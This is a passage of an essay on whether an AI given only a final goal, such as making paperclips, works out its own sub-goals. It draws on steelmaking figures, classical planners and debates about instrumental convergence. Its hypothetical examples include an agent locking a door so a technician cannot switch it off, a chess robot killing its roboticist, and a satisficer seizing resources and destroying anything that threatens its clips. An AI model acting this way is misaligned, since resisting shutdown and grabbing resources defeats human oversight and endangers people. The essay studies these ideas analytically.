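# Unstated sub-goals: whether an AI given only a final goal will work out and learn everything needed to reach it

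## The paperclip example and what it leaves unstated

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Writers on AI risk have used it for more than twenty years to argue that a very capable machine could have a trivial goal and still do enormous damage. Most of them assume that the machine would work out and learn the intermediate steps. A paperclip needs steel wire, wire needs steel, and steel needs ore or scrap and a great deal of heat, but none of this is in the instruction "make paperclips". People who have thought hard about the example disagree about whether a capable system given only the final goal would work out those steps and learn to carry them out, or whether its designers would have to put them in.

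The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the paperclip example into the academic literature with a short conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In a list of ways such a machine might differ from people, Bostrom uses paperclips to show that its motives need not resemble human ones. He writes that its sole goal could be something completely arbitrary, such as manufacturing paperclips, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system, after which the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

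Sources disagree about who thought of the example first. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, credits a mailing-list message by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. An older version of *Paperclip maximizer* on LessWrong, a sister site, credited Bostrom. The change of name matters more than who came first, because many readers took the story to be about an AI ordered to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the system some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks random from the outside. The question about means still arises, since a system with an accidental goal needs materials and methods as much as one with an intended goal.

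Neither of Bostrom's passages mentions furnaces. He did not need to argue that the machine would manage the metallurgy, because he had defined it as better than the best humans at practically everything. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which builds on Stephen Omohundro's work on the "basic drives" of AI systems, makes the assumption explicit. It uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and it separates final goals from the subgoals that an agent will routinely revise as it learns more. Under this definition, a machine that could not work out that making clips requires wire would not count as very intelligent. The definition is reasonable, but it leaves open whether any machine that people can build will meet it, and how the machine would acquire the ability.

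### From a finished clip back to the mine

Even the last step in making a paperclip, shaping the wire, is more complicated than people might expect. *How Do You Make Paper Clips?* (Invention & Technology, 1998) describes a reporter's visit to a factory in Mount Vernon, New York, owned by Labelon/Noesting, then one of three American paperclip manufacturers. Each machine there made 150 clips a minute by drawing galvanised steel wire from a spool, straightening it, running it past three tiny wheels that made three 180-degree bends, and cutting it off. The foreman told the reporter that the process wasn't complicated. Yet one American patent for such a device, *Machine for making "gem" paper clips*, has at least 26 figures. The inventor had to include rollers to remove the curve left in the wire by coiling, and a blade that at first cuts only partway through the wire to lock it in position for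 bending.

The wire comes from a mill, where workers pull hot-rolled steel rod, most of it 7/32 of an inch thick, through one or more dies. The rod comes from a steelworks. According to *#steelFacts* (2026), compiled by the industry's trade association, worldsteel, making a tonne of crude steel by the blast-furnace route takes roughly 1,370 kg of iron ore, 780 kg of coal, 270 kg of limestone and 125 kg of scrap. About 70 per cent of the world's steel is made that way. Electric arc furnaces supply the rest, and for each tonne they use about 710 kg of scrap and 586 kg of ore, with smaller amounts of coal and limestone and 2.3 gigajoules of electricity. A clip maker who cannot get enough ore may therefore be able to buy scrap, such as old cars, instead. Across both routes, the industry used 20.95 gigajoules of energy per tonne in 2024, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026*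 (2026).

Charles Frohman, the executive who showed the reporter around in Mount Vernon, estimated that American manufacturers make twenty million pounds of paperclips a year, or about 9,000 tonnes. Making that much steel in blast furnaces would take more than 12,000 tonnes of ore and about 7,000 tonnes of coal, not counting any steel lost in rolling and drawing.

Someone also has to own or buy the ore. Producers exported about two thirds of the 2.6 billion tonnes mined in 2024, and worldsteel records no production in Japan, which imported 96 million tonnes. A clip maker there depends on foreign mines, ships and contracts. Frohman explained that clips are heavy for their value, so freight is a big part of the business. His company sued Chinese firms for dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) when they began shipping clips to America, and won. The company had patented one of its designs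 in 1917, and Frohman would not let the reporter photograph one of the machines because of trade secrets. A newcomer to the trade would therefore need customers and finance, and in some cases a legal right to use the method or sell in the market.

More ambitious goals require longer chains of sub-goals. In his essay *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, considers what a whole world devoted to paperclips would require. His list includes better ways to extract raw materials, interplanetary missions, the energy to power them, and enough intelligence to coordinate the enterprise.

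### Sub-goals, know-how and unstated limits

The goal "make paperclips" leaves three things unstated, and it is better to consider them separately because a system might be able to supply one but not another. The debate often treats them as a single gap.

A sub-goal is a state worth reaching only because it helps to reach the final goal. Having a full spool of wire beside the bending machine is a sub-goal, and so is having ore at the furnace. Without the demand for clips, this manufacturer would have no reason to want the wire.

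Know-how is the knowledge and skill needed to reach a sub-goal, as distinct from aiming at it. Frohman said that most people, asked how paperclips are made, guess that somebody pours molten metal into a mould, which is the right material but the wrong method. The gap in know-how is wider for earlier steps in the supply chain. To get iron out of ore, steelmakers use coke, which worldsteel's *Steel and raw materials* (2018) describes as coal heated at high temperature in the absence of oxygen. Worldsteel also notes that steelmakers who start from scrap cannot remove copper during steelmaking, and that too much copper makes the steel lose its ductility, the ability to bend without breaking. This could ruin a paperclip, which consists of three hairpin bends, and nobody would discover the problem just by thinking about what a paperclip is.

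The history of the paper clip shows the same gap between aim and method. Office workers in the early nineteenth century already wanted to hold their papers together, but they used pins. Scientific American's *The Paper Clip* dates the first patent on a bent-wire clip to 1867 and the familiar Gem shape to around 1892. It cites the historian of technology Henry Petroski, who held that the Gem could come only after manufacturers had the right wire and machines that could bend it fast enough to sell a box of clips for pennies.

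An unstated limit is a restriction that the person giving the goal wants respected but did not mention. Steelmaking can kill people, and companies reported 74 deaths to worldsteel for 2025. It also emits an average of 1.92 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. Someone who orders a box of paperclips expects the supplier to take care to prevent deaths and to obey any law that applies to the emissions. The customer also expects the supplier to stop at one box, which is the limit that Bostrom's machine ignores.

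It is useful to keep limits separate from sub-goals and know-how because they affect the clip count differently. A system that overlooks a necessary sub-goal, or doesn't know how to achieve it, makes fewer clips, so the count shows the failure. A system that breaks an unstated limit may make just as many clips, or more. Judging a system by its clip count may therefore push it to find wire, but won't push it to spare the workers.

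Getting permission is a sub-goal only in some cases. A firm that cares only about sales still has a reason to obey trade law if a competitor can take it to court, so obeying the law is one of its sub-goals. That reason lasts only as long as somebody can enforce the law, and Bostrom supposed that the first superintelligence might be able to thwart any attempt to stop it.

### Behaviour, objectives and training

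How a machine might fill these gaps depends on how people build it. The bending machines in Mount Vernon show the oldest method, which is to program a behaviour. Their makers built the sequence of feeding, bending and cutting into the machinery. The machines therefore contain a good deal of know-how, but they have no objective, meaning something a system is set to achieve, or is scored on, for its own sake. A bending machine cannot order more wire when the spool runs out. When the company wanted each worker to look after about twenty-five machines, somebody had to fit automatic cutoffs. Designers using this method have to foresee each situation and build in the response.

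The alternative Bostrom had in mind is to program an objective. The designers write down a score and a procedure that looks for actions with a high score. Such a system is an optimiser, meaning that it selects actions or designs because they score well on an objective. In the current LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky and other editors define an "expected paperclip maximizer" as an agent that outputs whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Their more exact version counts how long each clip lasts. If clip *i* lasts *t*ᵢ seconds, the score is *U* = Σ *t*ᵢ, and the agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected score, E[*U* | *a*].

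Ore and wire appear nowhere in *U*. They can enter only through the expectation, which depends on the agent's predictions of what would happen if it bought some ore. A system's world model is the part that makes such predictions. Hibbard (2003) called a "simulation model of the world" the essence of intelligence in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky. A chess program can have a perfect world model because the rules of chess are short, but a model good enough for making clips would have to cover blast furnaces and freight rates. The LessWrong definition allows for gaps in the model, since the agent would do whatever science it needed to fill them. Learning then becomes another sub-goal, although the agent would need some idea of what it didn't know before it could try to find it out.

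Most of today's systems come from a third method, training on an objective. The designers write the scoring rule but leave the method of choosing actions to training, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a network over many trials to raise the score. Any sub-goals or methods the network ends up with come from training. The designers also can't assume that the finished system has a high score as its own objective. It may have acquired some other aim that happened to go with high scores during training, which is close to what Yudkowsky says he meant by the paperclips.

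Two kinds of training matter for the rest of the argument:

- **Reinforcement learning** is training by trial and error, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. In the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the learner gets no instruction about which actions to take and has to discover by trying them which ones pay. An action may also affect rewards that come much later, as digging ore would affect the supply of clips.
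- **Pretraining** is the first training of a language model, on predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. People have written down a great deal about coke and copper, so a model may pick up know-how that no designer chose to include. Developers then refine the model in "post-training", which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as an increasing focus of work on capabilities.

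### Where the parties divide

Someone can believe that a final goal determines its sub-goals and still doubt that any learner would find them, so it helps to treat these as two separate questions.

- Does a goal, taken together with the facts about the world, already imply its sub-goals, or does somebody have to add them?
- If the goal does imply them, can a learner find them, given that no clip appears until the whole chain is in place?
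- Where does the know-how come from: the designers, the system's own trials, or what people have already written down?
- Would a system that supplies the means also supply the limits? Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind their request. But would a system that had worked out the intention also act on it?

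## The view that sub-goals must be designed in

Between 2010 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, a self-described layman who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, argued that a final goal is never enough. He thought that people who want a machine to improve itself, gather resources or protect itself have to build those aims in, and that this will be as hard as the rest of the design. He was criticising the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), Yudkowsky's research organisation, which warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). LessWrong Wiki's *Perspectives on intelligence explosion* lists his writing on MIRI as "generally critical". By January 2011 one of his early posts, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, had more than 500 comments, and Kruel added a note saying that he could do much better by then, though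 he didn't change its conclusions.

Most of these exchanges were about whether an AI would take over the world, but the same reasoning should also apply to smaller sub-goals, such as buying wire or smelting. Kruel wrote that besides giving a system a goal "you also need to explicitly define how to achieve that goal".

### Kruel's argument

Kruel was answering Omohundro (2008), who claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless someone counteracts the tendency. His case against this, collected from several posts and comments, goes roughly as follows:

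1. An artificial agent does only what its designers have defined, or what their definition implies.
2. Intelligence is a potential. It allows an agent to reach its goals, but it supplies no reason to use more of that potential than the agent has been built to use.
3. An agent can improve only against some measure of success, and a vague goal doesn't provide one.
4. Each supposed drive, such as self-protection, is extra complexity that somebody has to specify correctly.
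5. A system with a modest goal will therefore do modest work. One with sweeping ambitions will exist only if people set out to build it and succeed.

To support the claim about potential, Kruel imagined a human infant without any evolved drives, such as avoiding pain or seeking food and status. He thought it would not grow up to try to get rich or rule a country, although it would have the same capacity for intelligence as anyone else. He also imagined an agent whose only instruction is to reach Africa. It might as well wait for continental drift to take it there, since it was not told to hurry. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could wait for paperclips to form by chance.

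Several readers thought the Africa example proved too little. One pointed out that an agent that waits for the continents to move is indistinguishable from a program that does nothing. Such programs exist, but nobody who wants to get to Africa would write one on purpose. Another reader calculated the loss from waiting. Suppose that being in Africa is worth 100 units to the agent, and that each year it has a 0.00001 per cent chance of breaking down. Waiting one year then lowers its expected score by 100 × 0.0000001 = 0.00001 units. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score will set off today to avoid even that tiny loss, without its designer having to tell it to hurry.

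Kruel accepted this for what he called a full-blown expected utility maximiser, but replied that this is a sophisticated design that people are unlikely to stumble on by accident. His concession narrows the dispute a good deal, because everyone could agree that an agent does only what its definition says or implies. They disagreed about how much a definition implies, and about whether people will really build the kind of agent whose definition implies a lot. The second question seems fairly easy to answer for a paperclip factory, because whoever pays for the system wants clips this year and will design it accordingly.

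Another commenter defended Kruel with what I'd call a programmer's version of the argument, which is harder to dismiss.

The commenter is right that a computer can't run "maximise *f*(*x*)", even with a perfect definition of *f*, and that a person has to write the first version of a search method, even if the method then learns as it goes. The method could be to try 1,000 random values of *x* and keep the best, or to remember the ten best so far and search near them. But a search method is not a list of sub-goals, and the same few lines of code could look for better paperclips or better bridges. Such a general method may not get far, though, since 1,000 random attempts at a blast furnace would probably produce no iron.

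Kruel's complaint that an agent with a vague goal has nothing to improve against is more convincing when the goal is paperclips than in the cases he used himself, even though a clip count is about as exact as a measure can be. The count measures only the end of the process. While a system is still learning to smelt, the count stays at zero whether the last attempt was nearly right or hopeless.

### Ten paperclips, and a hundred

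In one exchange, Kruel asked why a general AI would assume it had to understand the whole universe to find the best way to produce ten paperclips. A commenter replied, "You don't need to tell it to self improve at all," and listed what such a system would have to consider, including financial or political interruptions to supply, the collapse of civilisation, the amount of iron in the planet and the limited lifespan of the sun.

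That list begins with the words "Per day", which change the instruction. A system that has to make ten clips every day forever has a reason to think about the sun, but one that has to make only ten clips can soon finish. The reply shows how an endless goal can generate sub-goals that nobody wrote down, but it doesn't answer Kruel's question.

Another commenter gave an example with a finite goal. "Clip" is a satisficer, an agent that aims for a good enough result instead of the best possible one, and its job is to create 100 paperclips. But its programmers wrote the goal roughly as making sure that the universe contains 100 more paperclips than when Clip started running. Clip makes the paperclips, surrounds them with the most sophisticated defences it can devise, and sends out probes to destroy anything that might ever damage one.

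The story depends on how Clip handles doubt. If there were *N* clips at the start, its score is 1 when the universe holds at least *N* + 100 and 0 otherwise, so the expected score of an action *a* is simply a probability:

E[*U* | *a*] = P(clips ≥ *N* + 100 | *a*)

Clip can never be certain that its clips are safe. If the probability is 0.999999, an action that raises it by one in a billion still scores higher than stopping. Clip therefore satisfices on the number of clips but maximises the probability of having them. An agent that stopped once the probability reached 0.99 would make its hundred clips and switch off.

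As Kruel said, the designers' choices matter a great deal, but in Clip's case they have to add the stopping point rather than the guarding. One participant suggested adding one by telling the machine to build ten paperclips with ten kilojoules in total, and not to worry too much if it fails. Even this mild restriction would limit how the machine could make them. At worldsteel's average for 2024, ten kilojoules is enough to produce about half a gram of steel, so the machine would have to start from wire that somebody else had made.

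Nobody has built Clip, and the story assumes that it could devise the defences. Still, the story shows that Kruel's conclusion about modest goals needs an extra condition. A small order leads to modest work only if the system also has some reason to regard the job as finished.

### Does each drive add complexity?

Kruel's list of the drives that SIAI expected included self-improvement, rationality, self-protection, preserving the agent's own goals, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He thought these were very vague, closer to "being better at mathematics than Terence Tao" than to "winning at chess". For example, people know what it means to die, but it is unclear whether a program dies when it stops computing or when someone moves it to different hardware. Kruel held that designers would need a mathematically precise answer before an agent could care about self-protection.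 He compared the SIAI scenario to a self-driving car that protects itself perfectly in a crash but maximises the number of people it runs over, and questioned why engineers would get one of these so right and the other so wrong.

Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor who debated Kruel at length, replied that a complex phenomenon can follow from a simple hypothesis. To protect itself, for example, a paperclip maximiser needs only a world model good enough to predict that there will be fewer clips if someone melts it down. Its objective does not have to define death. It would have no reason to resist being moved to new hardware if clip production carried on as before. Bensinger also argued that few goals require great reasoning ability but make no use of material resources, so a designer who wanted an intelligent system that did not seek resources would have to choose from a much narrower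 set of goals.

Bensinger's reply moves the complexity from the objective to the world model. This still reduces the total complexity, because one model of how furnaces and people behave can serve every sub-goal, whereas Kruel pictured a separate specification for each. But the model has to be built or learned, and the system has to be able to search it. A more careful version of Kruel's argument addresses this. He accepted that very short algorithms can in theory produce extremely complex behaviour, but denied that any would do so with limited computing resources. This makes his objection a claim about how much computation is needed, which experiments can test.

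Bensinger complained that Kruel kept switching between the claim that a superintelligence is too hard to make and the claim that one would probably be safe if somebody made it. It is reasonable to doubt that anyone can build a machine capable of running a steelworks, but much odder to suppose that such a machine, once built and told to make clips, would understand that it needed ore and not mine any because nobody had told it to. Kruel's remarks about complexity and limited resources support the doubt about building the machine. His support for the idea that it would do nothing was the Africa example, which he admitted doesn't apply to a maximiser.

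Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives a different reason from Kruel's to doubt that AI systems will improve themselves. Salib argues that the incentives of a capable goal-seeking system are more complicated than the classic accounts assume. This argument is about what would serve the system's goal, so it assumes that a goal can give a system reasons for or against some means, even if its designers never mentioned those means.

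### Why chess programs don't seize computers

Sceptics drew a real example from chess. Omohundro's paper opens with a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources. Kruel asked at what level of general intelligence a chess program would begin to improve its own play without limit, and said that nobody could answer. Another critic on the forum called Omohundro's claim about chess false. Chess programs have a simple goal and play better than any human, yet they do none of these things, and the critic thought that infinite computing power would make no difference. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, also discussed chess and read Omohundro as describing the kind of AI that already exists.

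The critic was right about the programs. A conventional chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, discards the unpromising ones, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best score. It compares only legal moves, and its world model consists of the board and the rules. More processors might well help it win, but it can't consider acquiring them because no legal move would do that. Infinite computing power would let it play perfect chess but wouldn't give it any other actions to consider.

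Defenders of Omohundro made much the same observation and drew the opposite conclusion. They said that these programs have no sensors or actuators beyond the game and cannot model anything outside the board, so we can learn little from their good behaviour about a general system whose goal happens to be chess. One of them attributed the difference to architecture, since the goal is the same in both cases. This reply is sound, but in making it they concede something to Kruel. Omohundro had written about systems "of any design", and "sufficiently advanced" now has to include a broad world model and a broad choice of actions.

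How chess programs play is more relevant to paperclips. A commenter reminded Kruel that programmers usually tell a chess program what mate is, rather than how to deliver it, and the search finds a way. That is true when mate is within reach of the search. Earlier in the game it usually isn't, so for decades programmers also gave the program points for winning a rook or keeping its king safe, which are effectively sub-goals. The scoring function of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had some 8,000 such features. Kruel could have made more of this, because it shows that a program with a perfect world model and a precise goal still needed people to supply intermediate aims. But that help proved unnecessary in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play from the rules and the results of games against itself, without any hand-written values for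 the pieces.

### Aiming at an improvement and knowing how to make one

Ben Goertzel was a useful ally for Kruel because he was trying to build general AI himself. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel wrote that the institute's argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but that he did not accept them. In a separate comment, he said he doubted that the first human-level systems would rewrite themselves into something far more intelligent, because "they won't be smart enough to do that!" He added that nearly all learning involves some self-modification, which makes the two hard to distinguish.

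Forum readers objected to Kruel's phrase "toddler-level". They argued that a program that resembles a toddler in some respects might surpass adults in others, and that its source code would be far easier to read than a brain. Kruel quoted Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, who thought that the people who understood such a system were more likely to scale it up than the system itself was.

Goertzel's remark is about know-how. A system could work out that a better version of itself would make more clips without knowing how to write that version. His point is therefore compatible with Bensinger's, and it doesn't support the idea that somebody must write the aim of self-improvement into the machine. It also applies only to the first such systems, and gives no reason to think that later ones would lack the same know-how.

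### When people wrote everything by hand

Kruel's belief that somebody has to define everything fairly described how AI researchers had worked for about thirty years. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it could not yet carry out the operation, making that possible became a new sub-goal. Newell and Simon explained the idea with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The parent can reduce the distance to the school by driving, but the car won't start because it needs a battery, so the parent contacts a repair shop. The program could produce similar chains of sub-goals in puzzles and logic, but people had to tell it which operations there were and which differences each one reduced.

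STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, made the division of labour very clear. They developed it at the Stanford Research Institute, where it planned for a wheeled robot called Shakey. For every action, someone typed in the conditions that must hold beforehand, the facts that the action makes true and the facts that it makes false. One of their example problems was to turn on a light whose switch the robot could reach only from the top of a box. In simplified form, the planner had these actions to work with:

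| Action | Must be true first | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light | Robot is on the box; box is by the switch | Light is on | Light is off |
| Climb onto the box | Robot is on the floor, next to the box | Robot is on the box | Robot is on the floor |
| Push the box to the switch | Robot is on the floor, next to the box | Box is by the switch | Box is at its old position |
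| Go to the box | Robot is on the floor | Robot is next to the box | Robot is at its old position |

The planner works backwards from the goal:

1. It compares the goal, "light is on", with the list of current facts and finds that the goal is not among them.
2. It searches the "becomes true" entries for "light is on" and finds one action. That action's two conditions become sub-goals.
3. To get the box to the switch, the robot must push it, and to push it the robot must be next to it. "Robot is next to the box" becomes a further sub-goal, and going to the box achieves it.
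4. To get the robot on top of the box, the planner selects climbing. If it puts climbing before pushing, the push fails because the robot is no longer on the floor, so the planner has to find an order that works.
5. The finished plan is to go to the box, push it to the switch, climb on and turn on the light.

STRIPS derived the sub-goal of going to the box from the final goal and the table of actions. That is hard to reconcile with Kruel's claim that people must define how to achieve a goal as well as the goal itself. But if someone deletes the row about climbing, STRIPS can never turn on the light, because it can't discover that boxes bear weight or that a chair might work instead. It also assumes that an action changes only what the table lists, so if pushing the box would knock over a lamp, someone must anticipate that and add it to the table.

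Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s relied even more heavily on hand-written knowledge. Researchers on Stanford's MYCIN project interviewed doctors and wrote their knowledge of blood infections as several hundred if-then rules. To recommend a drug, MYCIN had to identify the organism, so it worked back through its rules to the laboratory results it should ask for. In one trial, specialists rated its prescriptions at least as highly as those of Stanford's medical faculty, but hospitals never adopted it for routine use. The computer maker DEC used an expert system, XCON, to work out which components each customer's order required. XCON saved the company a lot of money, but it grew to thousands of rules, and DEC had to employ people to keep revising them as its products changed. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the Stanford work, used the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" for the slow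 process of getting knowledge from experts into programs.

Douglas Lenat tried to overcome the bottleneck by starting Cyc in 1984, a project to write down the common sense that experts never think to mention, such as that dead people stay dead. He hoped that once Cyc knew enough, it could learn the rest by reading. His staff entered millions of statements over the following decades, and the system had some commercial uses, but it never became able to take over that work. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that no list of explicit rules would capture what people know from living in the world. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five predictions, including Dreyfus's criticism and Omohundro's paper on drives.

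Planners descended from STRIPS are still used where people can describe the actions completely, as in some warehouses and spacecraft. Steelmaking is harder to describe completely. Suppose an engineer writes an action called "melt scrap", with "have scrap" and "have electricity" as its conditions and "have steel" as its result. The planner will add a step to buy old cars for scrap on its own. If the engineer forgot to account for copper in the scrap, the plan will still meet every listed condition, but wire made from the steel may crack the first time it is bent.

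## The view that a goal already implies its sub-goals

Omohundro and Bostrom expect systems far more capable than STRIPS to derive sub-goals too. An agent that can predict the results of its actions should seek wire, steel and electricity because making paperclips depends on them, even if its designers never mention them. They also make the bolder claim that nearly any goal will lead a capable agent to protect itself, gather resources and improve its own abilities.

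### Choosing the action with the highest expected utility

Omohundro's argument uses a rule from economics, the one that LessWrong's clip maximiser follows. Written out in full, it weights the score of each possible outcome by how likely that outcome is:

chosen action = argmax over *a* of Σ P(*w* | *a*) × *U*(*w*)

- *a* is an action, or a whole plan made up of several actions.
- *w* is one way the world could turn out.
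- P(*w* | *a*) is the probability, according to the agent's world model, that the world turns out as *w* if the agent does *a*.
- *U*(*w*) is the utility of *w*, a number for how good that outcome is by the agent's objective. For a simple clip maker it is the number of clips.
- Σ adds up the results for every *w*, and "argmax" picks the *a* with the largest total.

Suppose the agent has an hour to run one of the Mount Vernon machines, which make 150 clips a minute. The spool is empty, so starting the machine now would produce no clips. Fetching wire from the storeroom would take ten minutes and leave fifty, enough for 7,500 clips, but the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the storeroom has run out. The expected utility of fetching wire is 0.9 × 7,500 + 0.1 × 0 = 6,750, against zero for starting now, so the agent fetches the wire.

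The wire affects this choice only through *P*, and keeping it out of *U* has practical advantages. If someone moves the wire to a shed, the agent only has to find out about the move, and the designers don't have to rewrite the objective. If the machine breaks down for good, wire becomes worthless to the agent, so it stops fetching it. If the designers added points for having wire, the agent might just stockpile it.

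The same arithmetic supports Bensinger's point about self-protection. If the agent predicts that a technician will turn the machine off after twenty minutes, it can expect only 3,000 clips even if the wire is there. Locking the door would bring the total back to 7,500. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies this reasoning to a chess robot, which tries to kill the roboticist because nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

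In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave a reason for a machine to follow the rule. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, using up time and energy for no gain. He cited a theorem that any agent that doesn't behave as if it were maximising expected utility is open to losses of this kind, and he expected self-improving systems to remove such flaws from themselves. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that avoids betting, or doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker, may lose little by having some inconsistent beliefs, and correcting them takes effort. Bostrom seems right about this, but it makes little difference to the wire example, since even a rather muddled agent could notice that an empty machine makes nothing.

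### Kant on ends and means

Immanuel Kant made much the same point in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are within their power, so far as reason has a decisive influence on what they do. Kant thought this followed from what it is to will something rather than merely wish for it. If a manufacturer claims to be set on making clips and knows that clips need wire, but doesn't bother to buy any when they easily could, they are either being irrational or not really set on making clips.

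Kant did not think people could work out the means in the same way. His example was dividing a line into two equal parts, which requires drawing two intersecting arcs from its ends. A person has to learn this from geometry, because wanting to divide a line doesn't include the idea of arcs. Similarly, clip makers have to learn about copper from metallurgy, which relies on experiments as well as reasoning. Kant also held that happiness is too indefinite an aim for anyone to work out exactly what to do to achieve it, which resembles Kruel's complaint about vague goals.

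Kant's principle applies only to means the agent needs to reach its goal. A clip maker that can use either ore or scrap needs neither in particular, so the principle doesn't commit it to getting either one. The expected-utility rule handles this case by comparing the two.

The idea goes back further, to Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, meaning what must be the case if a certain end is to come about. A house, for example, requires bricks and beams. Fourie (2025) applies this notion to AI in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, arguing that if training rewards long-term planning and the system then works somewhere with limited resources, acquiring resources can become necessary in this sense although no designer asked for it. Other behaviour that looks like pursuing a sub-goal may be an accident of the training data and a user's request combining in a way nobody foresaw.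 Because much depends on how far ahead the system plans, Fourie suggests shortening that horizon as one way to control such sub-goals.

### Specific means and general means

The arguments so far support the claim that a goal, together with the facts, implies its own specific means, such as wire for making paperclips. A stronger claim is that nearly all goals imply the same general means, such as resources, survival and self-improvement. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second without contradiction.

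Omohundro's short summaries of his view make the two claims easy to confuse. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a robot that aims to play good chess should try to stay on, because it will play no chess once it is off. Omohundro gives similar sentences for gathering resources, making copies of itself, improving its algorithms and resisting changes to its goal, and says that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with the logic. The logic is simple, but each sentence also includes a fact about the world, for example that "having more resources helps you play better chess". The bolder claim, that nearly every goal implies these sub-goals, is true only if a similar fact holds for nearly every goal. Omohundro thinks it does, apart from "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, which he considers irrelevant to most real systems.

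Bostrom calls the bolder claim the instrumental convergence thesis. He lists five things that would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations: survival, keeping its final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He argues that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

Bostrom attaches more conditions to these sub-goals than people usually remember. The reason to survive applies to goals that extend into the future, and software that can be copied may not care what happens to any particular copy. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example of an animal that stops needing some of its intelligence is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own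 brain. His argument for gathering resources without limit assumes a superintelligence with no serious rivals and self-copying space probes that take few resources to build. He says that agents without such technology may often gain too little from acquiring more resources to justify using the ones they have. A paperclip maker with one factory would be in that position.

### Do extra resources always help?

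Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to state the claim about resources mathematically. They imagine a universe divided into regions. An agent acts in each region, and its actions can use up or produce resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region, *U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ, and it always finds the plan that maximizes this sum. The interesting case is a region the agent doesn't care about, where *U*ᵢ is the same whatever happens.

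Much depends on what they call a "cheap lunch", a way of acting in a region that pays back whatever resources it needs and produces some more. Solar panels are their example, since they take energy to make but later return it. They prove three theorems about what the agent will do in a region where a cheap lunch is available:

1. If the cheap lunch doesn't interfere with one of the agent's best plans, there is a best plan that takes new resources from the region. There may be an equally good plan that leaves it alone.
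2. Let *u* be the most that the agent can achieve elsewhere without extra resources. If the cheap lunch would pay for a plan that scores more than *u* elsewhere, every best plan takes resources from the region.
3. If the agent does care about the region, but its state can change the score by at most Δ*u*, the same conclusion holds as long as the new plan scores more than *u* + Δ*u* elsewhere.

Suppose a clip maker can make 1,000 clips from the wire it has in stock, or 5,000 if it digs ore from a hillside. If it is indifferent to the hillside, every best plan includes digging. If spoiling the hillside is at most as bad for it as losing 3,000 clips, it still digs, because 5,000 is more than 1,000 + 3,000. If that limit were 4,500, the third theorem would no longer determine whether it digs.

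The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that people who already agree with Omohundro will find the theorems trivial. But the second theorem applies only when the extra resources allow a better plan by the standards of the particular agent's goal, so it is closer to a formal version of the claim about wire than of the claim about nearly all goals. They also prove a result that holds whatever the agent cares about elsewhere, for resources it can get without spending any, but this shows only that at least one of the best plans takes those resources.

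They get from the theorems to convergence by adding that real actions often yield more resources than they use, and that more resources let an agent do more. That seems true of making paperclips, but less clearly true of a goal with a deadline, because in the model only the final state counts and the agent loses nothing by taking its time.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use the model to answer people who expect powerful machines to trade with humans or leave them alone. The agent in the model trades only as long as trading gains it more than taking would. It also wouldn't ignore the earth just because there is more energy elsewhere, since it could use both. They note that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. At worldsteel's average energy use for steelmaking, a machine that captured all of that energy could make roughly half a kilogram of steel. This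 is a good answer to the suggestion that a clip maximiser would have no use for human land, but it assumes the machine is strong enough to take the land.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

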